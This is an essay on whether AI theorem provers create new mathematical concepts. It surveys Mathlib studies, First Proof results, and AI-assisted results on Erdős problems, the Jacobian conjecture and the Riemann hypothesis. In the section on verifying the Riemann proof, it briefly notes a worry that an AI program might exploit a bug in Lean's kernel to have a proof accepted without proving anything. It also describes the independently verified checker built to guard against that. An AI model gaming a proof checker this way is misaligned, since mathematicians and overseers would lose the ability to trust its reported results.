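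The model also assumes one fixed set of valuable statements that everyone agrees on. A new concept can break this assumption by making a statement more valuable. For example, Euler's fact about the number of areas with an odd number of bridges was worth little until people studied graphs. The program eventually reaches any particular valuable statement outside the literature, but the limits give no bound on how long that takes.

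### What mathematicians single out

If taste has to come from examples, one can try to learn it from the choices mathematicians have already made. Gangloff did this with Mathlib, recording which theorems its contributors had listed as the main results of a file, which appeared on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and which had a name, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. He then tested how well various measures predicted these choices.

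For two theorems from the same subfield, only one of which mathematicians singled out, the table gives the probability that a measure ranks that one higher. Guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| Use by later theorems | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| A language model that reads the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
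| Combination of features known when someone proves the theorem | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| That combination and the language model | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Aksenov and colleagues had proposed the score in the first row, among others, without testing it against mathematicians' choices. It is useful but far from sufficient. The combination in the fourth row favours theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on a deep chain of earlier results from several subfields. Adding information about later use did not improve this combination.

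A single set of weights for all subfields predicted slightly better than separate weights for each, although Gangloff had expected different subfields to value different things. Part of the pattern also carried over to the libraries of two other proof assistants, Metamath and HOL Light. These results are better evidence than HR or FERMAT provided that there is something stable to learn. As Gangloff acknowledges, the pattern may still reflect what mathematicians have collectively learned to value.

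The measures did less well when he made the choice harder. He took 1,467 of these theorems and had a language model write dull variations on each, such as special cases and weaker versions. Once he had removed clues in the surrounding text, the measure ranked the real theorem first in only 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing. That advantage disappeared on kinds of variation that were not in the training data. A program can therefore learn roughly what an important theorem looks like but still be unable to choose the best version of one, which is much of the work of stating a theorem well.

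Important definitions were even harder to identify. Mathlib's contributors have marked 2,735 of its 43,306 human-written definitions as main ones. Features available in advance predicted these choices with a score of 61%, compared with 55% for a language model and 68% for how much each definition was later used. Nothing about a definition's form predicted how much people would later use it. The test may be unfairly difficult, because every definition in the library had already passed human review. But the results agree with Lenat's conclusion about AM, and with the history of the Legendre symbol, since it took a century to show that the symbol was more than a trick.

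Gangloff suggests that a program exploring mathematics should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by what it later does with them. HR's productivity score was a version of this. But a program needs time to put its definitions to use, and meanwhile it has to keep all the ones that will turn out to be useless. FERMAT's network had become too large to use properly by the time it contained the concept of prime numbers.

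## Do language-model provers introduce new notions when they solve open problems?

AM, HR and FERMAT invented concepts but had no theorem to prove. Language-model provers are given a statement and succeed if they prove or refute it, whatever they invent along the way. Euler's task in Königsberg was similar, and it led him to count the bridges at each area of land. Provers settled hundreds of open problems in 2026, so we can look at what they had to invent.

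### Provers that work in Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, credits it with pioneering the technique of writing proofs directly in Lean. It treats a proof as a game, as AlphaGo treated Go:

1. Lean shows what remains to be proved.
2. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
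3. Lean runs each suggestion. If a tactic fails, the program drops it. If it works, the program has a new position to search from.
4. When nothing remains, the kernel checks the finished proof. The network then trains on the successful steps, so it suggests similar ones more often.

AlphaProof trained on about 80 million statements that a language model had translated into Lean. For a hard problem, it also generates many variations and trains on those before returning to the original.

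Euclid's theorem shows where such a prover can introduce something new. To prove that for every n there is a prime p no smaller than n, the prover has to supply p. Mathlib's proof does this with the line `let p := minFac (n ! + 1)`, which takes p to be the smallest divisor above 1 of (1 × 2 × … × n) + 1. Euclid's remainder argument then shows that p is larger than n. A prover that suggested p = n + 1 instead would get stuck trying to prove that n + 1 is prime, and the search would abandon that branch.

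A tactic can create an object. The `have` tactic states a lemma, and `let` names an expression for the rest of the proof. But Lean doesn't allow a new library definition in the middle of a proof, so a prover that only chooses tactics can't add one. It could still write out the condition for belonging to Boolos's set N wherever it needed it. AlphaProof's training does little to encourage the search for such conditions or lemmas, because it penalizes every tactic. A lemma is rewarded only if it shortens the proof at hand.

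AlphaGeometry, another DeepMind system, separates invention from deduction. As Chen and Jiang (2026) explain in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, a language model suggests extra points for the diagram, such as midpoints, and a symbolic program works out everything that follows from the rules of geometry. It solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. Like the colours in Black's chessboard puzzle, the extra points are not in the question, but each is a kind of point that geometry already has a name for.

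More recent provers, such as Gauss, write whole Lean files, so they can add any number of lemmas and definitions. But nearly all the definitions Gauss added to the sphere-packing project were basic.

### Provers that write in prose

Many of the advances of 2026 came from general-purpose language models with no special mathematical training, according to Castelvecchi. These models receive a problem in ordinary mathematical language, reason at length, and write a proof like one in a journal. Nothing checks the individual steps, so people add their own checks. Liam Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto feed each of ChatGPT's solutions back to it to look for errors, repeating this until it finds none. Language models miss many errors this way and report some that don't exist.

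*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that searches for proofs in rounds and accepts one only after a full verification panel has assessed it. Official graders gave the system 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the cutoff for a gold medal.

People can then translate the finished proof into Lean, which removes doubts about its correctness if the formal statement is right. Barreto did this for Erdős problem 1196 with software from Math, Inc.

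A model writing in prose can introduce any word or symbol, but the notions it introduces may not be useful. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes reading an AI proof that settled one of their own open problems. The proof was well written on the surface and introduced a lot of notation, but gave little intuition. The researcher felt that its author had "powered through to an extreme extent", past the point where most people would have looked for something simpler.

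### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten research questions whose answers they had found but not published, and gave anyone a week to solve them with AI. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger works. The project, *First Proof* (2026), deliberately tested only the last stage of research, "in which the question and frameworks are already understood". A system could therefore do well without creating any concepts.

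The rules of the first batch barred human mathematical help, but the organisers did not enforce them or grade the solutions. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that Google and OpenAI had solved eight of the problems at least in part, and the public three. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that everyone's attempts together included correct solutions to six to eight problems. In his essay *Mathematics in the library of Babel*, which Bessis quotes, he noted that people often develop "useful new objects, terminology, etc." while writing a solution, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". He also found it hard to identify the main ideas of the AI solutions, even the correct ones.

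*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The organisers first checked that several leading models could not solve the problems in 30 minutes. They then ran the four systems themselves, gave each 24 hours with no human input, and had 30 experts referee the anonymous solutions as if for a journal. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

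| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported the best score as "six or seven" because a technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer.

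The referees' reports are more informative than the scores because they compare the solutions with the human ones. Problem 7 concerned a shape that its contributors had just defined, built from ways of joining up the letters of a word. Sucharit Sarkar, who set the problem, thought the hard part was "comprehending" this concept. All four systems solved it, so they could reason about a definition that was not in their training data. But one solution introduced the word "admissible" and used it throughout without defining it, so the referees had to guess that it stood for a condition in the question.

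Problem 3 gave a system a chance to recognise a concept. Given weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability p, the task was to find the values of p for which the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, considered the link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture their main idea. The conjecture states that if n numbers have a non-negative sum and n is at least 4k, then the number of groups of k with a non-negative sum is at least the number of groups of k containing any one given number.

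ProofCouncil arrived at a condition about colourings that, after a change of scale, is a case of this conjecture. It did not identify the connection, and so missed a published theorem that would have settled the problem for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. It did prove the inequality for p = 2/k, where k is at least 6, a result the referees judged to be new. Bessis, by contrast, recognized that his category already existed in another subject, so he could use a result from there.

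Problem 9, which asked what a certain family of numbers counts, came closest to asking for a new definition. Three systems gave correct answers that differed from one another and from the human one. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was simpler than the human answer but "a bit more contrived and less natural". A description, like a definition, can therefore be new, correct and simple and still seem unnatural to experts.

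The most admired solution was ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5, about an equation for a randomly jiggling string that gets a push wherever its height is 0. The task was to decide whether the string can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The problem's contributors had spent four to five weeks showing that it can't. ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result by using a known tool, Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, in a different way. The rest of the argument was classical.

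Other solutions relied much more directly on existing work. Problem 2 was a variation on Richard Schwartz's theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and some kept his labels and his term "T-patterns" without crediting him. On Problem 6, a referee found that ChatGPT had followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Momus invented a definition of the main notion in Problem 10, but the definition was wrong. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, whose human proof needed a new way to distinguish two very similar questions.

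These reports support Litt's observation, but they cover solutions of at most 12 pages to questions chosen because they have short proofs. Solutions that short give little reason to develop a theory. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding the right definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving conjectures, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

The third batch, in October, used stricter scoring. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining these results with those from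 the second batch, because the problems and the scoring had changed. Still, at least one system solved each problem in the third batch. The writing remained weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

### Erdős problem 1196

Problems that have defeated people for decades are a better place to look for new notions, because the obvious tools have usually failed. The problem Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. Erdős and two colleagues considered primitive sets whose members are all larger than x. They asked whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a must be at most 1, plus an error that shrinks to 0 as x grows.

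Castelvecchi reports that people had always begun by translating the problem into probability theory. GPT-5.4 Pro kept to the language of whole numbers, but according to the mathematician Terence Tao, its solution implicitly connected the two subjects. A random walk makes such a connection explicit. Each step divides the current number n by a randomly chosen prime power that divides it, where each power of a prime p has probability log p / log n. At 12, for example, the step can divide by 2, 4 or 3, and the probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

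The walk moves only from a number to one of its divisors, so it visits at most one member of a primitive set, and the chances of visiting each member add up to at most 1. If the walk starts from a suitably chosen random number, far larger than the numbers being considered, its chance of visiting a large number a is close to 1/(a log a). This gives the bound Erdős wanted.

Every ingredient of the proof is old, including the formula that splits log n among prime powers, but no one had used them together without first recasting the problem in other terms. Jared Duker Lichtman, a specialist on primitive sets at Stanford, compared the solution to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

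### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points, each 1 from the next, gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the right spacing gives many more. In a large square grid of points with whole-number coordinates, every point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances equal to 1.

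The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes factorise further among the numbers a + bi. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor of each prime in different ways gives different points at the same distance from 0. There are 8 such points at distance √5 and 32 at distance √1105, where 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17. As n grows, we can use larger products, but the number of neighbours per point still grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n to the power 1 + δ once n is large enough.

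In May 2026 a model from OpenAI disproved this. For some fixed δ, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of points that exceed the bound. The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, which grew out of Kummer's and Dedekind's work on factorisation. Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought the solution itself should not be credited to any person.

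This result has the clearest case of reuse. In Asia Times, the mathematician Trefor Bazett reports that, a week later, people adapted the proof's central technique to settle the sum-product conjecture. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured that if one adds or multiplies pairs from a large set of numbers, the count of different sums and the count of different products cannot both be far below the square of the set's size. For example, the numbers 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2, starting from 1, have 19 products but 55 sums.

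The technique worked on a second famous problem within a week, so it has what Asvin G. calls breadth. But it was people who applied it to the second problem, and it was a method of construction that used existing notions. Erdős's random colourings also spread as a method, without any new definition.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions turns three numbers x, y and z into three others, each given by a polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches small volumes there. If the determinant is not 0, the map is one-to-one near that point, meaning that it sends different nearby points to different places. The Jacobian conjecture stated that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is one-to-one overall and another polynomial map reverses it.

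On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work leading to the map. Writing u for 1 + xy, the three polynomials are

- u³z + u(4 + 3xy)y²
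- y + 3xu²z + 3x(4 + 3xy)y²
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. Formal checks in Lean appeared the same day, and Ramos and colleagues added one in Isabelle.

The formulas don't show why the map works. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish, while three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao's post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) gives an explanation that builds on geometric accounts others had already found.

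Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. This multiplication is three-to-one. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any one of its factors could be L, with the other two making up Q.

It is also one-to-one near each pair L and Q that share no root. If L has the root 1 and Q has the roots 2 and 3, a small change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to L. One could not tell if Q also had the root 1. The resultant is a number, calculated from the coefficients of L and Q, that is 0 exactly when they share a root. Tao requires it to equal 1, which ensures that they share no root and also prevents moving a constant factor from one to the other, such as by doubling L and halving Q.

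The pairs that meet this condition form a four-dimensional space. Tao cuts it down to three dimensions by fixing one coefficient of the cubic at 1. Polynomials in three free variables then describe each remaining pair exactly once. In these variables, multiplication becomes a polynomial map in three dimensions that is one-to-one near every point but three-to-one overall. Up to simple changes of variable, this is the map Alpöge announced. Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why this cut works.

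The explanation uses no new concept either, because algebraists have used resultants since the nineteenth century. Unlike the formula, though, it breaks the problem into parts that one can check separately. Weinreich (2026), who argues in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that mathematicians should refuse to use AI, objects that Tao's explanation is itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao described a more limited role for AI, writing that he had discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. His post doesn't show how much of the explanation came from the chatbot, so it can't settle whether people still have to produce such explanations.

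According to Weinreich, tens of papers building on the counterexample appeared within a week, many written with a lot of help from AI. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### The August judgement and what came after

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, published in August 2026 on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, sorted the AI results so far into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others applied known techniques where experts had not thought of using them. The essay put the unit distance result in the second group and suggested that an expert in algebraic number theory would probably have found it if they had deliberately looked for a counterexample. It counted choosing the right direction and seeing unexpected connections as forms of creativity. It concluded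 that no AI had yet built "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, but that this might change soon.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the details:

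| | October release |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 |
| Solved completely | 63% |
| Special cases solved | 27% |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% |
| Counterexamples | 21% |
| Papers withdrawn within days | 3 |

The August essay's first category accounts for only about a fifth of these results. Length is no longer much of a limit either. In May, Castelvecchi reported that models could write proofs of three or four pages at most. The longest proof that Leech and colleagues discuss has 199 pages and shows that Riemann's zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved a fixed bound below 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

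In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich said that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Leech and colleagues are less sure that the 7/8 proof is original. The paper includes a new sieve, a method for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of primes, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. This need not be a minor achievement, since Deligne also finished proving the Weil conjectures by combining two existing methods. Four other papers in the release and at least one later paper use the result.

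In another October result, a model succeeded without a definition that people had been looking for. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. They wanted to know whether the same is true for solutions in fractions. If one could define the whole numbers as the fractions for which a certain equation has a solution, an algorithm for fractions would give one for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody could find such a definition. OpenAI's 62-page proof that no algorithm exists for fractions does not define the whole numbers at all, and relies on two other results from the same release.

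Roman Sauer recognised his own method in two of the solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he explains that the method replaces a smooth space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He and others had used it in two papers about curvature. The model used the method and those papers to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". They also fit the essay's second category, because the model found new uses for a concept that was already his.

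None of these experts pointed to a new definition that other mathematicians had begun to adopt. But they were commenting within days of the release, and Galois's groups took 39 years to become standard. For most of the results, outsiders cannot see whether the model tried notions that did not reach the final paper, because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten. The August judgement about "known techniques" still fits what experts have said about these results, though some of the proofs are now as long as books.

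## Did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis need new concepts?

Six weeks after OpenAI's October release, Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and it seemed as likely as any problem to need new concepts. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035.

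### What the hypothesis states

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on. Euler found that the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p gives the same number. Dunn (2026) explains why in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. The factor for 2 equals the sum of the terms for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 equals the sum of the terms for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying the two gives the term for every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once, and multiplying the factors for all the primes gives the term for every positive whole number exactly once.

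Riemann let s be a complex number in the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but exactly one complex-differentiable function extends it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has real part 1/2, and so lies on a vertical line called the critical line.

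The zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. To measure this, mathematicians give every power of a prime p the weight log p, and every other number the weight 0. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 each have weight log 2, the numbers 3 and 9 each have weight log 3, and 5 and 7 have weights log 5 and log 7, for a total of about 7.8. Up to 100, the total is about 94. The total up to x is close to x, and each zero with real part β adds to the error a wave whose height grows like x to the power β. If every β is 1/2, the error never gets much larger than √x. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis.

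Alpöge also proved the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, in which the numerators of the fractions follow a repeating pattern. For example, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + … carries information about how many primes leave remainder 1 and how many leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

Before the proof, some mathematicians were looking for a geometric explanation. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, describes a calculation that uses only the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 to approximate the first 50 zeros. The best approximation is accurate to about 55 decimal places and the worst to about three, and all the approximations lie exactly on the critical line. Getting a proof from this would require showing that the approximations converge to the true zeros as more primes are included. Alpöge and Claude's proof took a different route.

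### What Alpöge released and how people checked it

Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also had a draft in ordinary prose, written with Claude, that Maier puts at more than 250,000 pages. He chose not to publish it.

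*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition about 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value at every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) a value although the true function is infinite there. The real part of s is a real number, so Lean reads 1/2 as one half and not as the 0 in Rute's example.

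In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The library compiles without errors, as dozens of people had found on their own machines.
- The theorem in the library is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
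- Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accept the proof.

One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Breitner had only just written it, as he explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Earlier in 2026, AI models had helped people find a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and some people worried that a program might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads.

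The statements about L-functions needed more careful reading, because three of them were Alpöge's own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes their conditions one at a time to show which zeros each one excludes. For example, deleting the even terms from the zeta function multiplies it by 1 − 2⁻ˢ, which is 0 at every multiple of 2πi/log 2. These points have real part 0, so a statement that covered them would be false. The general statement therefore covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Alpöge could see that this matches what number theorists mean, which no checker could have confirmed.

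### Why a ceiling is enough

Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from that estimate.

The final step uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each non-trivial zero s with another at 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would come with one whose real part is 0.6, so it is enough to show that no zero has real part greater than 1/2.

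For this, the proof uses a smoothed sum over primes. Each prime power n = p^k up to y has weight (y/n − 1) log p, so numbers close to y count for very little. Let G(y) be this sum minus the amount expected on average. A zero ρ contributes y^ρ/(ρ(1 − ρ)) to G(y). If all the non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of a fixed number.

The hard estimate gives an upper bound but no lower bound. Roughly, for any small ε, one can combine sums of this kind so that the total stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), and one can choose Y as large as one likes.

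But the zeros produce waves, and a wave that falls a long way also rises a long way. Suppose a zero had real part 0.6 and the ceiling grew like y to the power 0.55. At y = 10¹⁰⁰, y to the power 0.6 is 100,000 times larger than y to the power 0.55, and a range from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁵⁰ is easily long enough for the wave to reach a peak, so the wave would exceed the ceiling.

Several waves could cancel one another's peaks, so the actual proof applies the Mellin transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, which turns each zero into a point where another function becomes infinite. The sums have positive weights, chosen so that the contribution of the zero in question can't vanish. High derivatives, chosen to focus on the ranges where the ceiling holds, would then detect any zero to the right of the critical line. Two proof checkers have separately verified that such ceilings imply the hypothesis.

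### Multiplicity for whole numbers

The proof of the ceiling derives from Stepanov's proof for curves over finite fields. Stepanov bounded the number of points from above by building a polynomial with a zero of high order, about √p, at each point. The order, or multiplicity, of a zero depends on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. In the passage Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge compares finding multiplicity for whole numbers to "something like differentiating whole numbers". The new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts.

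A theta function is a sum over squares, such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …. The coefficient of q⁴ is 2 because both 2 and −2 have the square 4. Multiplying the function by itself gives a series in which the coefficient of q⁵ is 8, because there are eight ways to write 5 as a sum of two squares. They correspond to the eight points at distance √5 that appeared in the unit distance problem. The function also has a symmetry that isn't obvious from its definition. If q = e^(−πt), then replacing t by 1/t multiplies the function by √t. Number theorists call functions with many symmetries of this general kind automorphic forms.

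A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another. It uses a theta function K(x, y), which has one family of symmetries in x and a different family in y. To lift an automorphic form f(x) that has the first family of symmetries, one multiplies it by K(x, y) and averages over all x. The result depends only on y and has the second family of symmetries. One can lift the result again with another theta function, and so build a chain. According to Maier, the chain in Alpöge's proof runs between unitary groups, which consist roughly of the transformations of complex spaces that preserve length.

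Each lift imitates one more order of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. This length matches Stepanov's choice of about √p for a count among p values. Alpöge thought this one detail would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

The chain alone does not give the ceiling. Naskręcki's guide also lists Galois representations, which use matrices to describe the rearrangements in Galois's theory, and bounds from Iwasawa theory, which studies how arithmetic quantities grow along an infinite tower of number systems. People understand this part least. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

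### Who contributed what

Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Mowshowitz notes that it starts with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant", so the work began with another company's result.

By his own account, Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas, both present in a simple test case and one of them already new. He led the work to a setting for the whole numbers that resembled the test case. The test case then suggested chaining theta lifts, and Claude proposed the length √X. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that there were tens of such moments.

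This is one participant's account, written within days of finishing, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But it is unusually specific, and he had an interest in claiming more credit than it gives him. If it is accurate, the person supplied the analogy with Stepanov and the machine found out how to make it work.

### Which parts were new?

Most of the ingredients existed before Alpöge started:

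| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| The zeta function and its link with primes | Euler and Riemann |
| Zeros of high order as a way of counting | Stepanov, 1969 |
| Theta lifts, Galois representations, Iwasawa theory | Established number theory |
| The "Stepanov determinant" | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| A chain of about √X lifts in place of multiplicity | Claude, by Alpöge's account |

The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the library, according to an analysis reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest builds the tools, many of which belong to mature theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. The library's size therefore doesn't show that it contains a large new theory.

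The chain of lifts is the best candidate for a new concept. Each link is an ordinary theta lift, so anyone in the field could have described the chain in existing vocabulary. The new idea is to make the chain grow with the sum and use its length as a substitute for multiplicity. Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that astonished experts. The comparison fits this step well, because Move 37 was already legal and AlphaGo's strength lay in choosing it. In Asvin G.'s terms, the idea behind the chain is an implicit concept, which changes what a solver tries without adding new moves.

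The chain could still lead to an explicit concept. The order of a zero is defined exactly for every polynomial, but the chain, as described so far, is a construction inside one proof. Someone might isolate the property that makes it work and define multiplicity for a class of sums over primes. That would be what Lakatos called a proof-generated concept, like uniform convergence, which Seidel found by examining Cauchy's proof.

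### How the proof became 58 times shorter

According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". On this view, the proof was enormously long because those concepts were missing, and better definitions should shorten it.

Volunteers first tried deleting code that the final theorem did not use. Jay reports that this removed at most about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the library, also suggests that unused code does not explain the proof's length, since every file except the last is imported by at least one other.

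On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released two rewritten versions that he, his colleagues and Claude had produced:

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 17.4 million | about 300,000 | about 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 801 | 792 |
| Reduction | | 58 times | 229 times |

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, and the compact edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed that the compact edition's theorems are identical to the original's and that six proof checkers accept it.

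Sernau described his method only briefly. He replaced definitions with what they stood for, looked for simplifications in the long, flat proof that resulted, and then packed the result into new definitions. To see why this can help, suppose one file defines f(x) as 2x + 2, another defines g(x) as x/2 − 1, and a third proves something about g(f(x)). Each file looks reasonable alone, but g(f(x)) written out in full is just x, so the proof needs neither definition. Some parts of the proof also needed completely different arguments, including one that removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old question about the number systems that Kummer studied.

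The reduction therefore came partly from better packaging and partly from new arguments, but Sernau didn't say how much each contributed. He described no new mathematical notions. Nugent asked Claude Code to do something similar with its definitions on a much smaller scale, but here Claude wrote all the code while people suggested directions. The original evidently had many poorly placed definitions and lemmas, as Aryal found in other proofs by language models.

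The two editions are also a reason not to judge concepts only by compression. The version for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one, even without counting its documentation.

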